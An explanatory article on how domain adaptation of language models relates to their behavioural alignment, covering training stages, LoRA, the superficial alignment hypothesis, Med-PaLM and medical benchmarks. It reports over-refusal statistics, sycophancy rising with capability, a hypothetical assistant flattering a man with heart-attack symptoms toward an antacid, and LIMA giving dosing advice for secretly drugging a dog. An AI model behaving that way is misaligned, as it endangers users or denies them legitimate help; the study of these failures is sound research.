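# Domain capability and behavioural alignment in adapted language models

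## How language models are adapted, and what competence and alignment mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, then train it again to answer questions and follow instructions as an assistant. Many organisations want a model specialised in their own field, such as medicine, finance or programming, so they train an existing model further on material from that field. This step is called adaptation, and it often raises the model's scores on questions from the field. Higher scores don't show that the model also behaves well towards its users, and researchers disagree about how the two are connected.

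### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model receives text as tokens (words or fragments of words), predicts the next token, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token more likely. This process does not take users' needs into account. The resulting base model may follow a medical question with an answer or with another medical question, since web pages do both. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) had to set explicit stop markers because base models sometimes continued into the next question.

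Continued pretraining trains a model in the same way as pretraining, but on narrower text, such as journals, case law or source code. The model learns the field's vocabulary, facts and habits, but it sees demonstrations of how to reply to a person only if the text happens to contain some. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known early case, OpenAI's code model Codex, which was made by training GPT models on 159 gigabytes of public Python files. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with a single attempt at each, while GPT-3, the general model of the time, solved none.

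Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with responses that the developer considers good, rather than on raw text. The model learns to reproduce those responses. General-purpose pairs teach a base model to follow instructions, and pairs from one field teach it that field's tasks.

In preference tuning, people or another model judge which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better, and training makes responses like the better ones more likely. Developers do this with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for its early assistant InstructGPT, or with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the compared pairs. *StatLLaMA* (2026) notes that DPO needs no separate model to compute rewards.

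Few developers publish what goes into each stage of training, but the Allen Institute for AI does so in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Its base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering. The assistant version then went through SFT on about 2.15 million prompts, preference tuning on about 260,000, and a final round of reinforcement learning. Roughly 5% of the SFT prompts and 10% of the preference prompts came from safety datasets, which cover such things as when to refuse. Material that deals directly with refusing and complying is therefore a tiny part of the model's training data.

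Base models and assistants are not always clearly distinct. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into the later part of base-model training to prepare for the training that followed. The meaning of "base model" also varies. *Keepace.ai* (2026), a report on a model for sports and health advice, uses it for whichever model the developers chose to build on. "Starting model" is a safer term for that, because adaptation often begins with a finished assistant.

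### Where domain training enters

A developer can train a base model on the field and then teach it to be an assistant, or can start with a finished assistant and train it on the field. Further training can disturb behaviour that a finished assistant has already learned. A base model has little such behaviour to disturb, but the developer still has to teach it how to behave as an assistant.

Starting from the assistant takes fewer resources and is sometimes the only option. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) note in *IKnow* that developers often withhold the base model for safety reasons, as with Phi-4.

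Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, compared the two routes by continuing to pretrain the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about two million recent news articles, once from the base model and once from the assistant. After a billion tokens, the assistant's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, had risen from 63.8% to 65.5%, but the share of prompts on which it followed every checkable instruction (such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword three times) had fallen from 35.3% to 22.6%. Its score on a test of truthfulness did not change.

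To repair the model, the same group then subtracted the original base model's weights from the original assistant's, which isolated what assistant training had changed, and added the difference to the base model they had trained on news. The resulting model scored 67.5% on MMLU and 37.5% on instruction-following, better than the original assistant on both. On grade-school mathematics under strict scoring, however, it scored 49.5%, against 75.0% for the original assistant.

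Many adaptations leave most of the weights alone. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction, which is the product of two thin matrices B and A:

W′ = W₀ + λ · (α/r) · BA

Here r, the rank, sets how thin the matrices are, and α is a fixed scaling number. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the correction has about 1.6% as many trainable numbers as the full matrix. Because the correction, called an adapter, stays separate, a developer can move it to a related model or adjust its strength λ after training.

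Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, tried both methods with about 17,000 Portuguese reports on oil-well drilling. An adapter trained on the assistant and applied at full strength made its answers worse than they were with no adapter, at every checkpoint and for both models. An adapter trained on the base model and then attached to the assistant did better throughout. It improved further at partial strength, with Llama 3.1 scoring 68.5% at λ = 0.4, compared with 63.2% at full strength. The score measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer in meaning, so it cannot show whether a model has lost knowledge or the habit of answering the question, though the researchers suspect the latter.

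The damage depends heavily on the model and the method. When Zhang and colleagues updated all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant on raw news text, its score on questions about that text fell from 34.7 to 0.2. The same training with LoRA raised the score to 37.2, and a small Qwen model's score barely changed when all its weights were updated. They ran each experiment once, on models of up to three billion parameters, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Starting from a base model doesn't guarantee that damage will be avoided either. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* examined Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, specialised versions of a general base model. It found little to moderate forgetting, but a reading of the errors showed that the models followed formats and constraints less well.

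Some adaptations train knowledge and behaviour together. *Keepace.ai* used SFT on sports-and-health data, then DPO on preference pairs from the same field, partly to make the advice safer. If such a model turns out to be careful, the cause may be the preference pairs rather than anything it learned about sport.

### Domain capability

Domain capability is a model's knowledge of a field and its ability to reason about it. Researchers usually measure it with exam-style questions, because these are easy to mark and have agreed answers.

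The standard medical exam for language models is MedQA, introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020). Its English portion has 12,723 questions from real and practice medical licensing exams, with 1,273 held back as a test set. A typical question gives a paragraph on a patient's history, examination and laboratory results, and asks for the most likely cause or the best treatment from four options. Random guessing scores 25%, and the best system in 2020 scored 36.7%.

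*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from 78.3% to 96.9% for 15 configurations of current language models run on the test set in October 2026, all above the 60% pass mark for human candidates. General models therefore score highly without medical adaptation, which leaves little room for medical adaptation to raise scores on this test.

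The multiple-choice format also raises the models' scores. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Mean accuracy dropped from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. The two medically specialised models, both versions of Google's MedGemma, had the two largest drops. Patients do not supply four options, so the usual score is too high even as a measure of knowledge.

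### Behavioural alignment

Behavioural alignment is how closely a model's responses match what users and developers want, which is for the model to be helpful, honest and careful, and to refuse when it should. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

Refusal is the part of behavioural alignment that researchers measure most. A response can decline a request to different degrees. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale that runs from a direct answer, through a hedged or partial one, a plain "can't" and a refusal that cites policy, to a response that lectures the user and refuses to discuss even safe related topics. A model can err by answering a request it should have refused, which is called harmful compliance, or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. Over-refusal often happens because a harmless request superficially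 resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program.

Models that comply with fewer harmful instructions do not consistently refuse more harmless ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions and matched harmless ones, and found almost no correlation between the two error rates (−0.10, indistinguishable from zero). On average, models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, though one small Llama model refused 57%. A comparison between models cannot show what happens when a developer trains one model to refuse more, and a trade-off may well appear in that case. Still, a model's refusal rate on harmful requests is, by itself, a poor guide to how well it serves users with harmless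 requests.

Some researchers use "behavioural alignment" in a second sense, to mean that a model behaves the way people do, mistakes included. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, with a footnote distinguishing it from the safety sense. They tested how well models predict the choices of some 208,000 participants in psychology experiments, and found that base models do this better than the assistants built from them. This doesn't count against the assistants, because a model that reproduces human reasoning errors is useful for psychology research but hazardous for a patient who relies on it.

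Behavioural alignment concerns how a model acts, rather than its motives. Intent alignment, by contrast, was defined by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an AI trying to do what its user wants. Under that definition, a model could behave impeccably and still be misaligned. The evidence on adapted models consists almost entirely of responses to prompts, so it bears on how they behave towards users, whatever their motives.

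### Telling "cannot" from "does not"

A model may give a bad response because it is incapable of a better one, or despite being capable of one. In an appendix to the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues proposed a test to distinguish the two cases. Suppose the user would prefer output A and the model gives output B. The model is misaligned if it can produce A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. If it cannot produce A, it is incompetent rather than misaligned.

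A model counts as capable of a task if someone can get it to perform the task by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning it on far less data than pretraining used, or using any other technique that draws out an existing ability. It also counts as capable if it succeeds at another task that requires the same ability.

They applied the test to buggy code, writing solutions to 30 programming problems that each contained a subtle flaw, such as an off-by-one error. They then gave Codex a new problem preceded by three worked examples, either all correct or all subtly flawed. Codex wrote worse code after flawed examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An explicit instruction to write correct code despite the earlier bugs helped only a little. The results after correct examples showed that Codex could write better code, but it was trained to continue text in the style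 of what came before, so it tended to reproduce the quality of the examples.

The demonstration has two weaknesses. First, the flawed examples might confuse the model, which would be a failure of competence rather than alignment. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much because public code, on which Codex was trained, contains many such bugs. Second, they assumed, without testing it, that a little fine-tuning would let Codex detect the instruction to write correct code. The second condition of their definition depends on that assumption.

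The definition is hard to apply because it is unclear what A and B stand for. If they are fixed outputs, such as two particular blocks of code, the model must be capable of producing exactly that A and of recognising situations that call for exactly that A over exactly that B. This is a strange requirement, and whether a model meets it would rarely be worth knowing. If A and B are properties, such as "working" and "buggy", the test becomes usable, but the user prefers working code only if all else is equal. Users also want code that is short, clear and easy to change, and a model that does badly on one of these may be balancing it against the others. Letting A mean "the best answer by the user's own standards" and B "anything worse" repairs the definition but makes A much harder to identify. The bug experiment probably avoids this objection, because it is hard to think of anything the user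 gains from an off-by-one error. Chen and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the definition has problems.

Asking whether a model cannot give the right answer, or can but does not, is still the most useful test available for adapted models, because the two failures call for different remedies. A model that lacks the ability needs more knowledge of the field, while one that has it needs training on how to respond, and training on more journals may not help. The two are hard to tell apart when a few hundred examples of good answers make a model careful, because it is often unclear whether the examples drew out an existing ability or taught a new one.

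### One question, four answers

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes to a health assistant that his chest has felt heavy and tight for forty minutes, his left arm aches and he is sweating. He thinks dinner caused it and asks which antacid to take.

A competent and well-behaved model recognises the signs of a possible heart attack. It tells him to call an ambulance now and not to drive himself, and leaves the antacid for later. It also says that it cannot diagnose him from a message.

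A competent but badly behaved model has the same knowledge. If the case were a MedQA question, it would pick heart attack from the four options. But the man has offered his own explanation and seems to want it confirmed, so the model agrees that dinner is the cause and suggests an antacid. This is the central case for the Codex test, because the model could have given the better answer and can tell when someone needs an ambulance rather than an antacid. Flatly refusing to discuss medical matters would also be bad conduct, even if it looked prudent.

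A cautious model that lacks medical knowledge does not connect the man's arm symptoms and sweating with his heart. It replies that it does not know the cause, but that chest pain can be dangerous and he should get emergency help at once, so he still ends up in an ambulance.

An ignorant but confident model tells him that he has strained a muscle and should wait until morning. The wrong diagnosis is incompetence, since the model had no better one to give. The confidence is harder to classify, because admitting ignorance is a separate ability. If the model can tell which questions it answers reliably, its confident tone counts as misalignment under the Codex test, though its wrong diagnosis does not.

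The model that recommends the ambulance from knowledge and the one that recommends the antacid would score high on an exam, and the other two would score low. The man is safe with the knowledgeable, well-behaved model and with the ignorant, cautious one. But caution can't fully replace knowledge, because a model that sends everyone with a stomach ache to hospital is not much use, and telling which pains can wait requires medical knowledge.

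### Three views

Researchers and developers who adapt models rely on one of three views, often without saying so. The first is that better domain knowledge improves behaviour, because much of the harm to users comes from errors, and a model with more knowledge of the field makes fewer of them. The second is that developers must train behaviour directly, with examples and judgements of good responses, because a model's knowledge does not determine how it uses that knowledge. The third is that domain training erodes behaviour the model had already learned, so an adapted model can have more knowledge than its starting model but behave worse towards users.

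## The view that better knowledge brings better behaviour

Some good behaviour is impossible without knowledge. For example, a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask a health assistant whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and a model that lacks this information cannot warn her, however careful its tone.

The argument amounts to a simple product:

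P(model warns) = P(model knows of the danger) × P(model warns, given that it knows)

A model that can identify the danger in 60% of dangerous drug combinations, and mentions it in half of those, will warn of the actual danger in 30% of cases. If further training on pharmacology raises the 60% to 90% and nothing else changes, the model will warn of it in 45%. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Safetywashing* that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents but could do more harm if someone uses them maliciously.

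In this example, the model still fails to mention half of the dangers it can identify. Training it on more pharmacology will not fix that. Anyone who expects better knowledge to be enough therefore needs a reason to think that models already apply their knowledge, or that they need very little training to do so.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use when responding to users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

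"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes LIMA, a model made by supervised fine-tuning of Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. The researchers took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

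Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to sixteen times as many examples from the same source did not improve it, but training it on better-written answers did. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations, but the model could still hold one, failing in 15 of 42 turns. Adding 30 sample dialogues cut the failures to 1 in 46 turns. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model what a conversation is, so it probably had the ability already.

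LIMA did less well on safety. Thirteen of its 1,000 training examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. In one of these, a user planned to slip a drug into the food of a neighbour's barking dog and wanted one that would look natural and have no side effects. LIMA recommended an antihistamine, explained that high doses can cause vomiting and that some dogs become excited, and gave dosing instructions. The model's knowledge of the drug made its answer more careful about side effects, but did not lead it to object to secretly drugging someone else's dog.

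Ten prompts are too few to measure anything precisely. More examples of refusal might well have helped, but adding them would have been more behavioural training. Zhou and colleagues chose the tone, selected the answers and wrote the refusals, so they showed that behavioural training can work with little data, but not that a developer can leave it out.

### The same behaviour from a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and changed no weights. They first measured how much alignment alters a model's word choices. They had the assistant Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how highly its base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The words that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or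 used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot".

These percentages understate the difference. At every step the base model was continuing an answer that the assistant had begun, and the two models differed most in the opening words. By this measure, a refusal to help with a burglary and an answer that plans it may differ in a single choice, such as opening with "I cannot" instead of "Sure". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also finds that most of what alignment adds appears in the first words of a response, and gives a mathematical example in which opening with "To find" changed the style of the whole answer.

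The second half of Lin and colleagues' work is better evidence. They wrote a prompt for base models, called URIAL, which is about 670 words long and contains instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with three example answers. They had OpenAI's models grade responses to 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones on a scale from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 4.72 for helpfulness and 4.96 for safety. The official assistant version, which had gone through full preference tuning, scored 4.50 and 5.00.

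Without URIAL, the same base model scored 1.50 for safety and 3.78 for factuality. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 1.57 and 3.14. The larger model was clearly more accurate but no safer, so here additional knowledge on its own did not improve safety.

The larger model could, however, behave safely when asked. It still scored 4.88 for safety when the prompt was cut to a single example, about renewable energy, so it had needed the written instructions but no example of a refusal. The smaller model scored only 4.29 with three examples, including one about a request for ways to torture a friend, and needed eight to reach 4.97. By the Codex paper's test, the untuned 70-billion-parameter model was misaligned rather than incompetent, because changing the prompt was enough to make it behave better. Greater capability seems to have made good behaviour easier to elicit. This is a weaker claim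 than that capability produces good behaviour, but it is still useful to developers.

### How far the hypothesis holds

Later work found that URIAL is a poorer substitute for training than it first appeared. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models, each given the URIAL prompt, with their official assistant versions on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions that a language model grades out of 10. The assistant version had the higher average score in all nine pairs. The gap was small for two models that Lin and colleagues had tested, but GPT-4's base model scored 6.50 with the prompt, against 8.99 for GPT-4 itself. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the same prompt scored slightly higher than the GPT-4 base model, at 6.67.

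Much of the gap came from the follow-up questions, where GPT-4's base model scored 5.04 and GPT-4 scored 9.03. The prompt contained no examples of follow-ups. Adding some raised one Llama model's score on these questions from 5.31 to 6.44, so examples can partly fix the weakness. More examples of ordinary requests also helped if they were good, but the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that prompting falls further behind training in small models and in languages other than English. Organisations often use small models when they adapt one to their own field.

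Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, questioned whether a few examples are enough, and whether the usual way of judging the results can show this. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On a test of school mathematics, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's chatty answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's terse ones 0.24% of the time. The preference votes in the LIMA study may therefore have overstated how good LIMA's answers were, at least on questions with a right answer.

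They also found that the models' formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while their reasoning kept improving as the training set grew. This counts against the claim that models acquire nearly all their capabilities in pretraining, but much less against the claim that they need few examples to learn a style.

Part of the disagreement is over what the hypothesis means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defined it in terms of the shortest computer program that can do a task well enough:

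C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ the score to reach, θ the model's weights, and P a program that may contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter. The hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model greatly shortens the program needed for many tasks. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked.

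A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on school mathematics, where none of the base models tested had scored above 29.6% unaided. The best results on following instructions took programs of about 1.25 megabytes, still far less than the terabytes used in pretraining. The researchers answer Raghavendra and colleagues by pointing out that program length depends on δ, since the last few points of performance may need far more information than the first seventy.

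This is a sensible repair, and it leaves the hypothesis fairly well supported for mathematics, translation and instruction-following, the three tasks they tested. They did not test refusal or honesty. Even if equally short programs turn out to be enough for those, someone still has to write them, and a half-kilobyte prompt can be written to produce flattery as easily as candour.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

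If knowledge brought good behaviour by itself, more capable models should do better on tests of behaviour. Ren and colleagues checked this across 26 chat models and 27 base models. They combined twelve capability tests, including MedQA, into one score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. For chat models, this score captured 71% of the variation in the twelve tests. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Every benchmark was scored so that higher meant safer.

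| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral judgements (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Quality of answers, graded by a model (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Users' votes between two answers (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
| Equal treatment of different groups (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.29 |
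| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by a model (TAP) | −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

The correlations might be high because developers who build more capable chat models also spend more on behavioural training. But the base models had no preference tuning, and among them the correlation was still 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.64 for MT-Bench, so capability probably explains much of the performance on those tests. Ren and colleagues strongly support the knowledge view when they advise that, if a benchmark captures something desirable and tracks capability this closely, researchers should expect later models to improve on it anyway and put their effort elsewhere.

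However, the benchmarks near the top of the table mostly reward a model for finding the right or the better answer. The tests of sycophancy and of conduct in text games measure what a model tends to do, and more capable models did worse on them. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and propensity, but warn against relying on it without measuring. The sycophancy result is directly relevant to the example of the man with chest pain who blames his dinner. Preference tuning alone can't explain that result, because the correlation among base models was almost the same, at −0.66. The result for weapons knowledge is true almost by definition, because the benchmark counts each correct answer against the model.

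Tests of calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, can easily mix knowledge and behaviour. The Brier score, a common measure, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models. It is the sum of two parts. The first is the gap between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. The second is p(1 − p), where p is the rate of correct answers at a given level of confidence, which shrinks towards zero as a model approaches perfect accuracy. A model can thus improve its Brier score by learning more facts, without becoming better calibrated. When Ren and colleagues measured the confidence gap alone, the correlation with accuracy fell to 0.20.

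Their models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have reduced sycophancy in their most capable models through training. The correlations also use general capability, measured across separately built models. Training one model on case law may raise its legal knowledge without changing its general capability, in which case even the high correlations give little reason to expect better behaviour.

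### General models against medical tools

In June 2026, Eric Oermann of NYU Langone and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* that looks at first like a direct test of this view. They compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two tools built for clinicians (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI) on 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench items.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer than MedQA to testing behaviour. *Medmarks* (2026) describes it as a set of 5,000 conversations, most of them computer-generated, between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. Physicians listed criteria for a good reply to each conversation, and 262 of them, from 60 countries, wrote 48,562 criteria in all. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) gives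 including a necessary fact and avoiding jargon as typical criteria. A reply gains points for meeting some criteria and loses points for meeting others, which describe things it should avoid. A language model checks the reply against each criterion, and the weighted total gives the score.

heise online's *Medicine* gives these results:

| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
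| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

The general models scored higher on both the MedQA exam and HealthBench, which fits the idea that the system with more knowledge also behaves better, but something other than exam knowledge must account for much of the spread in HealthBench scores. Claude and OpenEvidence were 0.6 points apart on MedQA, or three questions out of 500, but 14.4 points apart on HealthBench. Gemini scored higher than GPT-5.2 on MedQA and almost nine points lower on HealthBench.

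*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that both vendors rejected the study. Peer reviewers had already objected that general models train on the answers to public benchmarks, and that this could also bias the three AI models that served as judges. In response, Oermann and colleagues added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and had three physicians rate each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing which system wrote it. The general models again scored highest, averaging between 3.52 and 3.62, which answers the objection about benchmark training fairly well. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, found these ratings among the most compelling parts of the study, but noted that they favour fluent, conversational models. This resembles GPT-4o's preference for chatty wrong answers in mathematics.

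UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce because the full set of real queries is not public. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, which Oermann denies. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physician raters. None of these tests followed patients. A trial at Oxford in which ordinary people used models raises separate doubts.

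Even if the published scores are right, they can't show that knowledge produced the better behaviour, because general models have had heavy preference tuning as well as more training on everything else. This problem especially affects HealthBench, which rewards clear communication and attention to context as well as medical accuracy. Scores on it have risen quickly, from 32.0 for GPT-4o to 67.2 for GPT-5-thinking in OpenAI's own tests, and some of that rise may come from training models to answer in the way physicians' criteria reward. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes training directly for this, using 2,000 HealthBench prompts with the score as the reward.

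The two clinical tools also serve a different purpose. Adam Rodman, a physician who uses OpenEvidence, regards both as reference works, and a reference work may reasonably give a short answer with citations, whereas HealthBench gives higher scores to fuller conversations. The comparison therefore varies knowledge, preference tuning and purpose at once. To separate them, researchers would have to start from a single model and change only its knowledge or only the way it is trained to answer. Google came close to the second with its medical model Med-PaLM.

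## The view that behaviour must be trained directly

If good behaviour depends on direct training rather than on knowledge, training should be able to improve a model's behaviour without adding to its knowledge. There should also be models that have the knowledge and still answer badly.

### Med-PaLM

In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, the 2022 paper on Med-PaLM, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google began with Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. It answered 67.6% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with 50.3% for the best earlier system. The researchers got this score by having the model reason through each question eleven times and taking its most common answer.

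Flan-PaLM also answered 140 questions of the sort people type into a search engine, such as whether blood in phlegm is serious. Clinicians found only 61.9% of its answers in line with scientific consensus and thought 29.7% could lead to some harm.

To improve the answers, the researchers used a technique called instruction prompt tuning. A language model begins by turning each token of a prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A developer can also give the model vectors that correspond to no words, known as a soft prompt, and adjust their numbers through training. Med-PaLM's soft prompt had 100 vectors of 18,432 numbers each, or about 1.84 million trainable numbers. The researchers placed it before a written prompt containing instructions and examples. Training left Flan-PaLM's weights unchanged, so removing the soft prompt restores the original model exactly.

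Five clinicians wrote answers to consumer health questions as training data. They discarded questions for which they could not write an ideal answer, which left 40 examples. The researchers trained several versions, and a clinician ranked the versions' responses to help choose the final one.

Nine clinicians then rated answers from Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and human clinicians without knowing which was which. Five people with no medical background rated how helpful the answers were. The figures are percentages of answers:

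| Rating | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| Extent of possible harm: any harm at all | 29.7 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Likelihood of harm: harm likely | 19.4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Leaves out important information | 47.2 | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
| Shows some correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3 | 95.4 | 97.8 |
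| Helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6 | 80.3 | 91.1 |

Clinicians rated how badly someone could be hurt by acting on an answer (extent) and how likely any harm was (likelihood). The table's figures for extent cover everything from mild harm to death. The share of answers that could lead to death or severe harm fell from 11.0% to 1.7%. Some figures vary slightly within the paper, which also gives 92.9% for Med-PaLM's agreement with consensus and 5.9% or 6.0% for its extent of harm.

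Comparing Flan-PaLM's 67.6% on the exam with its 61.9% for consensus means little, because the questions and the marking were so different. The improvement from Flan-PaLM to Med-PaLM is much better evidence. Med-PaLM's weights were frozen and it had only 40 examples to learn from, so most of the knowledge behind its better answers must already have been in Flan-PaLM. By the Codex paper's test, Flan-PaLM was misaligned on many of these questions rather than incompetent. The ratings are still rough, since only one clinician rated each answer and had to imagine what a patient might do with it.

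### Whether the examples taught medicine

The main objection is that the clinicians' 40 answers contained medical facts as well as showing how to answer. If the model learned those facts, its behaviour may have improved because of the added knowledge.

The rise in correct recall, from 76.3% to 95.4%, supports this less than it seems to, because the raters only had to say whether an answer contained any correct and relevant fact, and Med-PaLM's much more detailed answers could pass more easily. If the model had learned a lot of medicine, it should also have made fewer mistakes. The share of answers with incorrect or inappropriate content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%, about thirteen times the clinicians' rate, though on a separate rating the share showing incorrect recall fell from 23.1% to 16.9%. With 140 answers, either change could be due to chance. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the model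 learned to go into more detail, which left fewer omissions and more room for errors.

The training examples also shared no questions with the test. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers applied the same technique to exam questions, and the resulting model scored 67.2% on MedQA, almost the same as Flan-PaLM's 67.6%. That model had a different soft prompt from Med-PaLM, so the result is only indirect evidence about Med-PaLM's medical knowledge. Still, if a soft prompt trained on exam questions didn't raise the exam score, one trained on 40 consumer questions is unlikely to have added much medical knowledge.

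Larger sets of examples can teach more. Kumar, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, describe DiagnosticSLM, a 3-billion-parameter model for car repair that they built at Hitachi. They continued the pretraining of a Llama base model on 206 million tokens of automotive text. They then gave it SFT on 52,000 general examples and about 20,000 automotive ones, followed by DPO. To see what each stage contributed, they tested different combinations on 876 multiple-choice questions based on practice material for a mechanics' certification exam:

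| Training added to the Llama base model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| Automotive text | 23.5 |
| General examples | 30.7 |
| Automotive text, then general examples | 37.8 |
| General and automotive examples | 38.2 |
| Automotive text, then general and automotive examples | 44.4 |
| Automotive text, then general and automotive examples, then DPO | 45.3 |

Including the automotive examples raised the score by about seven points, whether or not the model had first been trained on the automotive text. The objection is therefore serious when a fine-tuning set is this large. However, some of the examples were multiple-choice questions, which may have taught the model the format of the test as well as facts about cars.

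The table also shows why a higher exam score after behavioural training is weak evidence that the training taught any facts. After training on automotive text alone, the model did slightly worse than random guessing, because it chose option C for 868 of the 876 questions. Adding general examples raised its score by 14 points. A model trained on the same examples without the automotive text scored only 30.7%, so the text had taught the first model something about cars, but the model could not show this knowledge until it had learned how to answer.

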